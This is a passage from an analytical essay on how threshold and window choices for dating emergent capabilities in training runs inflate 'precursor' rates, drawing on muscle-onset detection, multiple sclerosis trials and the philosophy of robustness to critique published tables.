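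These figures depend heavily on the assumption that test results are independent. Suppose a model that has just passed a test has a 90% chance of passing the next, and one that has just failed has a 90% chance of failing again. It still passes half of its tests in the long run, but the expected wait for ten consecutive passes falls from 2,046 tests to about 38. A fixed test set and slow drifts in the model both produce this kind of persistence. Real waits can therefore be far shorter than those in the table, which makes a long window a weaker filter.

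### Windows in checkpoints and windows in steps

Billa tested the models every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. A window of ten consecutive checkpoints spans nine intervals, so it covers 900 steps early in training, 4,500 in the middle and 18,000 late. A window of three covers 200, 1,000 and 4,000.

The same w therefore covers 20 times as many steps late in training as early on. In the version with five model sizes, the 1.8-million-parameter model learned the middle level of multiplication at step 5,200 and the hardest level at step 56,000. With a window of ten, it would have to stay above the threshold until step 6,100 on the middle level and until step 74,000 on the hardest.

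The Pythia checkpoints have a similar problem. Because the early checkpoints are at powers of two, three consecutive checkpoints cover 384 steps if they start at step 128 and 2,000 steps if they start at step 10,000.

A window defined in steps would cover the same amount of training for early and late capabilities, but the checkpoints may be too sparse for it. On Billa's schedule, a 1,000-step window contains 11 checkpoints early in training and three in the middle. After step 50,000, it's shorter than the gap between consecutive checkpoints.

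Whether to measure the window in tests or in training steps depends on what the window is for. More tests protect against lucky scores, and a researcher can get the same protection by giving each checkpoint more questions. The number of steps matters more for establishing that a capability is stable, because the model has to keep it over a stretch of training.

### Muscle onset

Researchers in other fields also date events using a threshold and a window, and some have tested their rules systematically. Movement researchers, for example, often need to know when a muscle became active. They record its electrical activity with electrodes on the skin (electromyography, or EMG) and commonly date the onset to when the smoothed signal exceeds its resting level by one to three standard deviations within a sliding window.

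In 1996, Hodges and Bui compared 27 versions of this rule, combining three settings each for the smoothing, the threshold and the window length. Most versions gave onset times that differed significantly from those an experienced examiner had marked by eye.

In *Analysis of statistical and standard algorithms for detecting muscle onset*, Tenan, Tweedell and Haynes (2017) tested 605 algorithm settings on 103 recordings from 18 volunteers who bent an elbow or straightened a knee against a small weight. Three researchers marked the onset in each recording twice, without knowing which recording it was, and the team used the average of the six marks as the reference. The team also made artificial recordings by joining half a second of rest to one second of activity, so that the true onset was at 0.5 seconds.

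Twenty-one settings remained for the real recordings after screening removed those with large errors, frequent failures or results that depended on signal quality. Six of these were statistically indistinguishable from the visual reference. Two of the six were threshold rules, and these had the widest confidence intervals of all 21. The other four used Bayesian change-point analysis, which estimates the probability that the signal changed at each moment. This method did best overall and worked well with a required probability from 60% to 90%.

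Researchers who study emergence could use the same method as the artificial recordings. They could simulate accuracy curves with a known emergence step, add realistic noise and measure how far the detected step is from the true one for each combination of θ and w. Tenan and colleagues caution that their artificial onsets were more abrupt than real ones, because a muscle recruits its fibres gradually. Simulated accuracy curves would also need to include slow learning to avoid being too abrupt.

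A long window has another disadvantage if a machine must react to the onset. In an experiment in *Review of electromyography onset detection methods for real-time control of robotic exoskeletons*, the signal had to stay above its threshold for only 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers set the threshold separately for each person and movement, between one and three standard deviations above rest.

### Disability in multiple sclerosis

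In multiple sclerosis, the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. Neurologists rate the resulting disability on the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A relapse can raise the score for months before the patient recovers, so most trials count a rise as progression only if it is still present at least 3 or 6 months later. The required rise acts as a threshold and the confirmation period as a window.

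The choice of rule makes a large difference. In *Assessment of Definitions of Sustained Disease Progression in Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis*, Healy, Engler and colleagues (2013) applied different definitions to the same patients, and the share with sustained progression on the EDSS ranged from 15.8% to 42.2%.

In a much larger study, Kalincik, Cutter and colleagues (2015), in *Defining reliable disability outcomes in multiple sclerosis*, compared 48 definitions on 16,636 patients with a combined 112,584 years of follow-up. They combined three ways of setting the starting score, two sizes of increase and four confirmation periods, each with and without a requirement that the increase last until the end of follow-up. The definitions detected between 0.41 and 1.14 events per patient per decade, and the confirmation period explained more of this range than any other choice. All 48 definitions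 agreed on only 2,656 of the 14,129 events that at least one of them detected. (The paper gives this as 17.3%, but the two counts work out at 18.8%.)

Kalincik and colleagues then looked at patients with at least five more years of follow-up, to see how often the disability had lasted. With the most stable set of definitions, the results were:

| Confirmation period | Events that persisted for five years |
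|---|---|
| 3 months | 70% |
| 6 months | 74% |
| 12 months | 80% |
| 24 months | 89% |

They recommend 12 or 24 months and consider the loss of sensitivity small. Part of the improvement may be automatic, because if the five years start at the first increase, an event with a 24-month confirmation has by definition already lasted for two of them. A study of emergence that judges long windows by how often the capability persists should start counting after the window ends.

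The patients had a median of 6.6 months between visits, so a 3-month confirmation often relied on visits about twice that far apart. Patients who came more often had more detected progressions and recoveries, just as testing a model more often gives it more chances to cross θ by luck. Longer confirmation periods reduced the effect of visit frequency on recoveries.

Studies in this field can date a confirmed event to the first increase. *Cross-sectional brain volumetric measures and disability outcomes in relapsing–remitting multiple sclerosis*, for example, requires six months of confirmation but dates each outcome by the first change in the score, which matches the definition of T. The number of possible definitions has also kept growing. *Defining secondary progressive multiple sclerosis* (2016) evaluated 576 definitions of when patients enter the later stage of the disease, in which disability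 worsens continuously.

### Capabilities that fade

A model can pass w tests in a row and later lose the capability. Billa tested Pythia-410M on logical deduction problems that require putting several items in order. The model's accuracy peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and later fell to 4%. A rule with θ = 0.25 and a window of one would detect emergence here. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model partly lost induction. Its induction score, which measures how strongly the model's best induction component attends to the earlier occurrence of a pattern, fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training.

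One option is to require accuracy to stay above θ until training ends, like the strictest definitions that Kalincik and colleagues tested. But a single test score that fell below θ by chance near the end could then cause a real event to be missed, and this would be more likely in a longer run with more tests.

It seems better to date the loss as a separate event. *Persistent progression independent of relapse activity in multiple sclerosis* takes this approach to disability and counts an improvement only if it lasts at least six months. For a model, a capability would count as lost at the first of w consecutive checkpoints below θ. The researcher would keep the original emergence date and report how many capabilities later disappeared.

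### Emergence near the end of training

With a window of w checkpoints, a capability that first appears in the last w − 1 checkpoints can't be confirmed, however well the model performs. If the window is ten checkpoints and they are 2,000 steps apart, confirmation comes 18,000 steps after the capability first appears. That is 18% of the 100,000-step runs that Billa used for the three smallest models.

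One of Billa's side experiments shows how this could remove an event. Billa froze half of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps of training. The model then learned the hardest level of multiplication, which it had not learned in the normal run, with a detected emergence time of step 84,000. Only nine checkpoints remained, including the one at step 84,000. A window of three checkpoints confirms the event, but a window of ten would miss it even if accuracy never dropped again.

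A run can also end before the capability has had time to appear. Billa stopped the 151-million-parameter model at step 18,000 because of limited computing power, and by then it had not learned the hardest multiplication level. The other models that learned this level did so between steps 43,000 and 56,000. The smallest model completed its 100,000 steps without learning it. Both models count as missing events in Billa's total of 142 out of 144, but only the smallest model's result is evidence that the model had difficulty with the task.

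Howe calls a run budget-censored if the capability would have emerged with more training, and distinguishes it from runs in which the model learned the wrong structure or could not learn the right one. For each definition, Kalincik and colleagues calculated a second, higher rate that included increases that lasted until the end of follow-up but began too late to be confirmed. The same calculation for a training run would also count every capability that was above θ at the final checkpoint but had not yet stayed there for the full window.

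## Why do stricter thresholds and longer windows raise the precursor rate?

A stricter rule either leaves the measured emergence step unchanged or moves it later, whatever the shape of the accuracy curve. The internal change stays at the same step, so some changes that came after emergence under a loose rule come before it under a strict one. This raises the precursor rate even if the changes have nothing to do with the capability.

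One rule is stricter than another if neither its threshold nor its window is smaller and at least one of them is larger.

### Why a precursor stays a precursor

Let G be the step at which the internal change happens in a given run. Suppose the researcher finds G from the internal measurements alone, so that it doesn't depend on θ or w. The change is a precursor under the looser rule if G < T(θ, w). If a stricter rule with threshold θ′ and window w′ still detects the event, then

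G < T(θ, w) ≤ T(θ′, w′),

and the change is a precursor under the stricter rule too. A change that was not a precursor can become one, because T may move past G. The reverse would require T to move earlier, which is impossible.

Therefore, when two rules detect the same events, the stricter one gives a precursor rate at least as high as the looser one. The proof requires no assumptions about the models, the noise in the tests or the connection between the change and the capability, so the result would hold even if the researcher had picked G at random.

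In the invented run, the internal change at step 4,000 is a precursor under seven of the eight rules that detect the emergence. It comes too late under the other rule, θ = 0.3 and w = 1.

If accuracy never falls during training, the change is a precursor exactly when accuracy at step G is still below θ, so the precursor rate is the share of events in which accuracy was below θ when the change happened. Suppose that in ten runs, accuracy at step G was 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.34, 0.41, 0.46, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.78, and that all ten models later reach at least 0.9. The precursor rate is 40% for θ = 0.3, 70% for θ = 0.5 and 90% for θ = 0.7. A researcher who reports only the 90% leaves out that in six of the ten runs, the model already answered more than a third of the questions correctly when the change happened.

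The proof doesn't cover two rules when one has the higher threshold and the other has the longer window. Billa switched between two such rules, from a threshold of 0.1 over five checkpoints to 0.5 over three. The precursor rates for the four smallest models were 86%, 88%, 38% and 25% in an early version of the study, and 71%, 75%, 38% and 38% in the third version. Two rates fell, one rose and one stayed the same.

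The rule is probably not the only thing that differed between the versions. The hardest parity level emerges on the smallest model at step 19,000 in the early version and at step 1,000 in the third. For the rule alone to explain this, accuracy would need to reach 50% on three tests in a row from step 1,000, then drop below 10% so often that the model did not pass five tests in a row until step 19,000. That is hard to believe on a task where guessing scores about 50%.

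### How lost events can lower the rate

The precursor rate can still fall if the stricter rule loses events. Suppose the looser rule detects n events, m of them with a precursor, for a rate of r = m/n. The stricter rule loses a events that had a precursor and b that did not, and c of the remaining events gain one. The new rate is

(m − a + c) / (n − a − b),

which is lower than r exactly when

a(1 − r) > c + br.

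If 80 of 100 events have a precursor, losing ten of those 80 lowers the rate from 80% to 70/90, or 78%. If two of the remaining events also gain a precursor, the rate returns to 80% (72/90). These opposite effects cancel out, so neither is visible in the rate.

A stricter rule tends to miss capabilities that the model learns late or incompletely, because the run ends before the window is complete or accuracy levels off below θ. An internal change also has the most time to occur before a late capability, so the missed events are likely to have precursors. Missing them partly masks the rise in the precursor rate among the events that both rules detect, where the rate cannot fall.

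### How often a meaningless signal comes first

The proof gives only the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how likely the internal change is to fall in the extra time that a later T provides. The effect matters most when a researcher watches an internal measure until the capability emerges and counts any signal along the way, because a longer wait gives more chances to find one.

Suppose the signal is meaningless and occurs at random, at an average rate of λ per step. The chance of no signal in a single step is about 1 − λ, so the chance of none in T steps is (1 − λ)^T, which is very close to e^(−λT) when λ is small. The probability that at least one signal comes before emergence is therefore

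1 − e^(−λT).

With one signal every 2,000 steps on average, λ is 0.5 per 1,000 steps, and the false precursor rate is:

| Detected emergence time | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False precursor rate | 39% | 63% | 92% | 99% |

Delaying the detected time from step 1,000 to step 2,000 raises the precursor rate by 24 percentage points, while delaying it from step 5,000 to step 6,000 raises it by only three, because a signal has almost always occurred by then. Stricter rules therefore inflate the rate most for capabilities that emerge early.

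The proof still applies if the researcher takes the first signal in each run, because G is then fixed, but G changes with T if the researcher takes the largest or most recent signal before emergence. For example, using the lowest value of a measure before emergence as the signal would give a precursor rate of 100% on any data, because that value precedes emergence by definition. Billa avoids this in the current version by looking for the lowest RankMe within the first 10,000 steps, regardless of when the capability emerges, although any capability that emerges after step 10,000 then automatically has a precursor.

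Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, show how often an alarm can sound for no reason. They trained small transformers on modular addition and tracked the probabilities that each model gave to the correct answers. Over short stretches of training, they fitted a linear description of how these probabilities changed. The alarm sounded when the error of that description exceeded a multiple of its baseline for the run. They then tested the alarm on 17 runs with new seeds, five of which grokked:

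| Error needed for an alarm | Alarm before grokking | Alarm in runs that did not grok | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The most lenient alarm has a precursor rate of 100% and the longest lead, but it also sounded in 11 of the 12 runs without grokking. The formula gives a rough estimate of how often a random alarm would also reach 100%. The runs without grokking lasted up to 6,000 steps, so their alarms correspond to a λ of about 0.41 per 1,000 steps. In the main set of runs with the same training settings, grokking came at step 3,398 on average. A random alarm with that λ would sound by then in 76% of runs, and would come before grokking in all five runs about 25% of the time.

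For the rule that requires ten times the baseline twice in a row, the same calculation gives a 32% chance of a false alarm per run and about a 4% chance of false alarms in four or more of the five runs. The precursor rate of 80% is therefore better evidence than the rate of 100%. Neither is strong evidence, because there are only five runs and the calculation makes the crude assumption that false alarms come at a constant rate.

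A stricter alarm has the opposite effect from a stricter emergence rule. Raising the alarm threshold can only delay G, for the same reason that raising θ can only delay T, so it lowers the precursor rate or leaves it unchanged. Wang and colleagues call the lead time threshold-dependent for this reason and report it together with the false alarms. They date grokking to the first step at which test accuracy crosses 99%, so an alarm can sound at nearly any point during the rise in accuracy and still count as early.

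Researchers who predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings use the same formula to calculate how well random alarms would do. In *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction*, a prediction is correct only if the seizure comes after a 10-minute gap and within a 30-minute period. The chance that a random predictor sounds an alarm in a period of that length is 1 − e^(−FPR × SOP), where FPR is the rate of false alarms and SOP is the length of the period. Because that length is fixed in advance, the chance of a lucky prediction does not depend on how long the patient waited for the seizure. When a precursor may occur at any time before emergence, the period has no fixed length and grows each time the researcher tightens the rule.

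*Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* adds a significance test. If the random predictor correctly predicts each seizure with probability q, the binomial distribution gives the probability that it predicts at least as many as the real system did. The system did better than chance for every patient except one.

The same test applies to emergence. Suppose a study finds a precursor for six of eight events, and λ is 0.5 per 1,000 steps. If the capabilities emerged at step 1,000, meaningless signals would precede at least six of the events about 5% of the time, so the result is moderately good evidence. If they emerged at step 5,000, this would happen 98% of the time, so the result is worthless as evidence.

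Medical statisticians know a related problem as immortal time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* uses the example of Nobel laureates. A scientist has to stay alive until the award to count as a winner, while no such condition applies to the scientists in the comparison group, so winners appear to live longer. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* describes the same flaw in a study that found Oscar winners lived almost four years longer than their peers. A reanalysis of the data found no significant difference. (A later study of more than 2,000 performers, *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, again found that winners live longer, so the effect may be real even though the first analysis was flawed.)

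In a study of emergence, the internal change corresponds to the prize and emergence to death. A capability counts as having a precursor if the change happens before it emerges, which favours capabilities that emerge late. A stricter rule for detecting emergence makes every capability's recorded emergence later, so more capabilities have a precursor. For the same reason, finding that capabilities with a precursor emerge later on average does not show that the internal change delays them.

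### Billa's rates as counts

The third version of Billa's study gives precursor rates for seven rules and four model sizes, all at the hardest level, L3. The internal change is a collapse of RankMe followed by a recovery, and both must come before emergence. Each model has eight tasks, so every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of events:

| θ | w | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | All four models |
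|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6/8 | 6/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 18/32 (56%) |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5/7 | 6/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 17/31 (55%) |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5/7 | 6/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 17/31 (55%) |
| 0.6 | 3 | 7/7 | 7/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 22/31 (71%) |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7/7 | 7/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 24/31 (77%) |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6/7 | 6/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 18/31 (58%) |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7/7 | 7/8 | 5/8 | 4/8 | 23/31 (74%) |

On the smallest model, the rate first falls, from 75% at θ = 0.3 to 71% at θ = 0.4, because one event, the hardest multiplication level, is lost. That event must have had a precursor, since otherwise at least six of the remaining seven would have one. At θ = 0.6, the two events still without a precursor gain one, and the rate reaches 100%. Lengthening the window at θ = 0.5 also raises the rate to 100%, from five of the seven events with a window of three to six with a window of five and all seven with a window of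 ten.

The model with 1.8 million parameters gains one precursor at θ = 0.6 and no more at 0.7. For this model, a window of five changes nothing and a window of ten adds one precursor. The model's eighth event has no precursor under any of the seven rules.

The two larger models both start with three precursors out of eight and gain one at θ = 0.6 and another at 0.7. With a window of ten, the 7.4-million model gains two and the 25.2-million model gains one. Counts in the table fall only because of the lost event, as the proof implies.

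Billa concludes that the rates are "stable across threshold choices", then writes in the next sentence that higher thresholds and longer windows "mechanically increase precursor rates", because later emergence gives RankMe more time to complete its collapse and recovery. The stability claim is fair for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5, where the only change is the lost event. It is wrong for the table as a whole, since the combined rate rises from 55% to 77% between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7. Billa's explanation for the increase is correct, and it means that the higher rates are not extra evidence for the precursor.

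Nearly all the movement comes from the easy tasks. Under the default rule of 0.5 for three checkpoints, every hard task that emerged on these four models had a precursor, 11 out of 11 in total. None of the 11 can lose it under a stricter rule, and no stricter rule in the table loses any of these events. All the gains must therefore come from the five easy tasks on each model:

| θ | w | Easy tasks with a precursor | Hard tasks with a precursor |
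|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6/20 (30%) | 12/12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6/20 (30%) | 11/11 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 11/20 (55%) | 11/11 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 13/20 (65%) | 11/11 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7/20 (35%) | 11/11 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12/20 (60%) | 11/11 |

The rate for easy tasks more than doubles. We would expect this if the internal change happens early in training, because a short delay then matters only for capabilities that emerge at about the same time as the change.

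The spacing of the internal measurements also contributes to the higher precursor rate. Detecting a collapse and recovery requires several measurements before emergence. Billa notes that on the 7.4-million and 25.2-million models, fewer than three came before the easy tasks emerged, which made a precursor impossible to detect. The zero out of five on each of these models under the default rule is therefore not evidence that the precursor was absent. When a stricter rule places emergence later, more measurements come before it, and a collapse and recovery that were already there can be counted as a precursor.

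Guessing may explain some of the jump between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.6. On parity and three-digit comparison, a model that guesses can pass at 0.5 by luck, but 0.6 is more than six standard errors above its expected score. The higher threshold, like a window of ten, therefore tends to move the date from a lucky streak to the step at which the model learned the task. The published table doesn't identify the tasks that gained a precursor. No model gained more than two, which matches the number of tasks at this level that can be passed by guessing (two of eight), but this could be a coincidence.

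If guessing is the explanation, the higher rate is more accurate for those tasks, because the looser rule dated their emergence too early. A mechanical increase is therefore not necessarily an error, but the rate alone is not enough to tell whether the stricter rule corrected a date or made it too late.

### Why accuracy does not give a lower bound

In the same version, Billa describes the accuracy-based precursor rates as a conservative lower bound because emergence comes earlier when measured by log-probability. But an earlier event is harder to precede, which is a reason to expect lower precursor rates under log-probability.

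Let L be the step at which log-probability passes its midpoint. Billa found that L always came before T, the date based on accuracy. Every internal change that precedes L therefore also precedes T, but a change between L and T precedes only T. So for the same set of events, the precursor rate based on accuracy is at least as high as the rate based on log-probability.

Suppose log-probability in the invented run passes its midpoint at step 2,000, while the emergence date based on accuracy is step 8,000 for θ = 0.5 and w = 3. The internal change at step 4,000 then comes 4,000 steps before the accuracy date but 2,000 steps after the log-probability midpoint, which is too late to count as a precursor if emergence is dated by log-probability.

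The mistake may come from two meanings of "conservative". Waiting until accuracy reaches 50% is conservative about the capability, because the researcher doesn't credit the model with a skill it cannot yet use. But it also makes a precursor easier to find, because the internal change has more time to come first.

The upper bound can fail slightly when the two metrics detect different events. On the smallest model, log-probability detects the hardest multiplication level, which accuracy misses at θ = 0.5. With this extra event, the log-probability rate at L3 could be as high as six out of eight (75%), which would exceed the accuracy-based bound of five out of seven (71%).

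Figures in the current version of the paper confirm the direction. For the hard tasks at all three levels on the 85-million-parameter model, the precursor rate is 89% when Billa dates emergence by accuracy and 22% when Billa dates it by the log-probability midpoint. A cautious estimate would use the earliest date at which the researcher is willing to say the capability exists.

### Rates that are already at 100%

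If the precursor rate is already 100%, it stays there under any stricter rule that leaves at least one event. When r = 1, the left side of the condition for a fall, a(1 − r), is zero and the right side cannot be negative, so the condition cannot be met.

The inflation still occurs, but it is visible only in the lead times. Each event's lead grows by exactly as much as the rule delays T. In the invented run with a window of three, raising θ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the lead from 1,000 to 5,000 steps, while the precursor rate stays at 100%.

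Xu's study of grokking has precursor rates at the 100% ceiling. Its internal signal is the commutator defect, which measures how much the model's parameters depend on the order of two training updates. The onset is the first step at which the defect exceeds both ten times its baseline and a fixed minimum of 20. This definition doesn't use test accuracy, so the proof applies directly. The onset came before grokking in 15 of 15 runs on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of 11 on SCAN, which involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The SCAN count excludes a twelfth run that grokked but had no detectable onset. With that run included, the SCAN rate across all detected events is 11/12, or 92%.

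Xu's accuracy threshold of 0.98 is already strict. Raising it to 0.99 could not produce an exception among these 26 runs, but lowering it might, since the signal would then have to appear before accuracy had risen very far. The faster runs are a stricter test of this than the slowest ones, where a lower threshold would probably make little difference because the signal appeared in the first tenth of the time to grokking (a lead of 90–97%).

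The ceiling also makes the combined rate look less sensitive to the threshold than the rate for easy tasks alone. In the third version of Billa's study, 11 of the 31 events at θ = 0.5 were on hard tasks and already had a precursor. Between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.7, the combined rate rises by 23 percentage points, while the rate for easy tasks rises by 35.

In the current version, Billa replaced the table with a statement that the hard tasks have a precursor rate of 100% at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 and for windows of three, five and ten. Because the rate was already 100% under the loosest of these rules, the stricter ones could not change it. The rate did change on the easy tasks, but for those the current version reports only that the threshold affects which tasks have a precursor.

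## Which unchanged results count as evidence?

An unchanged result supports a claim only if it would probably have changed had the claim been false. The stricter rules could not have lowered the 100% precursor rate for Billa's hard tasks, so the unchanged rate under those rules is not evidence. Statisticians planning clinical trials have to decide in advance which alternative analyses are worth running, and their criteria apply to θ and w with little change.

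### Three questions about a proposed check

*Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) counts an alternative analysis as a sensitivity analysis only if it meets three conditions. It must address the same question as the main analysis, it must be one that could lead to a different conclusion, and if it did, there must be real doubt about which conclusion to believe.

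Morris and colleagues illustrate the second question with a trial of Baduanjin, a Chinese exercise routine, in 222 students. Suppose some students' muscle-strength measurements are missing. The researchers first compare the group means using complete cases only. Then they fill in each missing value many times, drawing from a normal distribution with its own mean for each group and the same variance for both, and compare the means again. The second analysis makes the same assumptions as the first, so it will give nearly the same answer, even though it looks more sophisticated. Morris and colleagues liken this to running one analysis twice and taking comfort in the agreement. They allow that the comparison can show whether the imputation software works.

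They suggest finding empty checks before running them by trying to invent a dataset on which the two analyses disagree. Suppose the main rule is θ = 0.5 with a window of three, and the internal change comes before emergence. Raising θ to 0.7 cannot reverse that order on any accuracy curve, but lowering it to 0.3 easily could. If accuracy stays at 0.35 from step 3,000 to step 6,000 and then passes 0.5, an internal change at step 4,000 comes before emergence under the main rule but after it under the looser one.

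The third question excludes unreasonable settings. Guessing scores 50% on parity, so a threshold of θ = 0.3 identifies only the step at which the model learned to write ODD or EVEN. If the precursor rate for parity fell at that threshold, the lower rate would not be credible, so the check should not be run.

The loosest rules make the most demanding checks, but they are also the easiest to dismiss. A chance-adjusted threshold mostly solves this problem. If the model must close a fifth of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, θ is 0.2 on addition and 0.6 on parity. Both thresholds are loose, but a sceptic could accept them.

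### Onset and mastery

Trial statisticians call a precise description of the effect a trial should measure an "estimand". The guideline ICH E9(R1), which the FDA issued as guidance in 2021, defines a sensitivity analysis as one that keeps the estimand and varies the assumptions behind the estimate. Additional analyses done to understand the data more fully are supplementary and generally carry less weight.

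Morris and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 67,800 men to be invited or not invited to an ultrasound scan for swollen arteries in the abdomen. A fifth of the invited men declined. The main analysis estimated the effect of being invited, and another estimated the effect on men who would have followed their assignment in either group. The two effects can differ without either estimate being wrong.

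The step at which a model first gets 10% of answers right differs in the same way from the step at which it gets half of them right. The first marks the onset of learning and the second is closer to mastery, which is Billa's stated reason for choosing 0.5. If RankMe collapses before both, the finding is broader than if it collapses before mastery alone. If it collapses after onset but before mastery, the mastery result still holds, but the looser description that the collapse comes "before the capability appears" is wrong. A developer who needs a warning before a model can do something even occasionally should look for a precursor of onset, because a precursor of mastery may come too late.

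The same goes for changing the metric. An internal change that comes after the log-probability midpoint but before mastery is still a precursor of mastery.

Thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55, by contrast, are two approximations of the same thing. Nothing about mastery singles out 0.5, so a conclusion that holds at 0.55 and fails at 0.45 is fragile. Whether two analyses address the same question is a matter of judgement, and trial statisticians don't fully agree on it either. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* (Thabane et al., 2013) includes different cut-off points for an outcome among the changes that a sensitivity analysis can test. Morris and colleagues accept alternative definitions when it is uncertain which one captures the intended outcome. In one trial of antifungal drugs, for instance, the outcome included "fever resolution", which was hard to define, so the researchers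 tried several definitions. A researcher who varies θ should therefore first write down what the threshold stands for, then test only values that could stand for the same thing.

### Agreement between analyses that share their data

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when agreement between methods, such as seven rules that give similar precursor rates, counts as evidence. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that researchers analyse a problem with several simplified models that share one biological assumption. If the models agree despite their different simplifications, the result probably depends on the shared assumption. Levins summarised the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Schupbach 2018, *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*).

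The philosopher William Wimsatt quantified the benefit of using several methods. If each of n methods misleads with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n mislead is p^n. With seven methods and p = 0.2, that is about 1 in 78,000.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models cannot be independent, because they share an assumption by design. They also called robustness analysis a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Both criticisms apply to a table of precursor rates, because its rows share the same sources of error and recalculating a date adds no data. Billa's seven rules all use the same training runs, 1,000 questions per task and RankMe measurements, so an error in any of these affects every row.

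Weisberg replies in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that a theorem which holds across many models can have a degree of confirmation even without direct evidence for it, once its structure is clear. Lehtinen makes the more modest claim that robustness strengthens indirect links between evidence and hypothesis without making the result highly probable. Lehtinen's view seems about right for θ and w. Varying them can't make up for too few runs, but it can show that the conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary number.

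Schupbach does not require checks to be independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried the pollen of other plants, and then inorganic powders, and saw the same motion. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared nearly everything except the particles, but each excluded an explanation that the previous ones had left open. The other pollens ruled out the shape of the first pollen as the cause, and the inorganic powders ruled out a vital force in living matter. On Schupbach's account, an unchanged result supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis would explain it and a remaining rival would instead explain a changed result.

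Schupbach also cites a result that changed with the method. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which biologists named mesosomes. The structures appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. A precursor that appears only at θ = 0.7 may also be an artifact of that setting.

For a precursor, the rivals and the checks that bear on them look like this:

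| Rival explanation | Check that could exclude it | Check that could not |
|---|---|---|
| The model was already learning the task when the change occurred | Lower θ | Higher θ |
| Brief dips in accuracy delayed the detected emergence until after the change | Shorter window | Longer window |
| The change occurs early in every run, whatever the model learns | Comparison with other early events | Any θ or w |

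Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits when the checks are models instead of experiments. Varying θ falls between the two, because the accuracy curves are real data but the different dates come from calculation alone.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's severity requirement leads to a similar standard. Data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Suppose the claim is that the RankMe collapse precedes the onset of learning, and the rival is that it happens partway through. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.7 would leave a 100% rate unchanged under either hypothesis, so this test has no severity. Now suppose that lowering θ to 0.2 has a 90% chance of leaving the rate at 100% if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if the rival is true. This test has an 80% chance of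 exposing a false claim. An unchanged rate is 4.5 times as likely under the claim as under the rival, so a reader who began with even odds should now give the claim a probability of 82%.

### Results that could not have changed

Billa writes in the third version of his study that the core findings are invariant to θ and w because they depend on the geometry of the representations, not on the definition of emergence. He lists three such findings. One is the collapse floor, the lowest value that RankMe reaches on each task. Another is that the collapse is deepest in the layers nearest the output, which held in 28 of 32 combinations of task and model. Neither calculation uses accuracy, so both results would be the same even if random numbers replaced the accuracy data. They are invariant by construction, which is not evidence of robustness.

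The third finding ranks five internal measures by how often they precede emergence, with RankMe at the top. The argument is wrong here because RankMe's precursor rate depends on the date of emergence, as Billa's own table shows, although the main text describes the precursor rates as unchanged. To test the ranking, Billa would have to show how each measure compares with RankMe under every rule. RankMe's margin is not large even under the main rule. On the smallest model, its rate is 71%, compared with about 62% for a measure computed from the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the parameters.

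The collapse floor's invariance to model size on modular arithmetic does count as evidence, because the floor could have varied much more. It averages 2.12 across the five sizes, with a standard deviation of 0.17, or 8% of the mean. On multiplication, it varied by 42%.

Billa identified a spurious invariance of this sort himself. An alternative measure, which describes how quickly the spread of the data falls off from one direction to the next, varied by only 10% across model sizes on both addition and multiplication, so it looked more stable than RankMe. But it was stable because of how the models were initialised. The larger models began training with the measure already at its floor, so there was no collapse to compare.

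### Results that we could predict in advance

Under stricter rules, a precursor rate can fall if events are lost, but otherwise we know before looking at the data that it will hold or rise. Checking this is useful mainly for testing the software, like the second analysis of the Baduanjin trial. If the rate falls when no event has been lost, there is probably a mistake in the code, or the step of the internal change depends on the emergence date.

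The event count is more informative, because raising θ could have removed many events. At θ = 0.7, 119 of 120 events remained, so nearly every model that got half of the answers right went on to get at least 70% right. But this is a finding about the capabilities, and it would hold even if RankMe had never collapsed.

A high rank correlation between emergence dates at two thresholds can also be almost guaranteed when the dates are widely spread. Billa's dates run from step 100 to step 56,000, so a delay of a few hundred steps will leave most pairs of tasks in the same order.

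### Results that could have gone the other way

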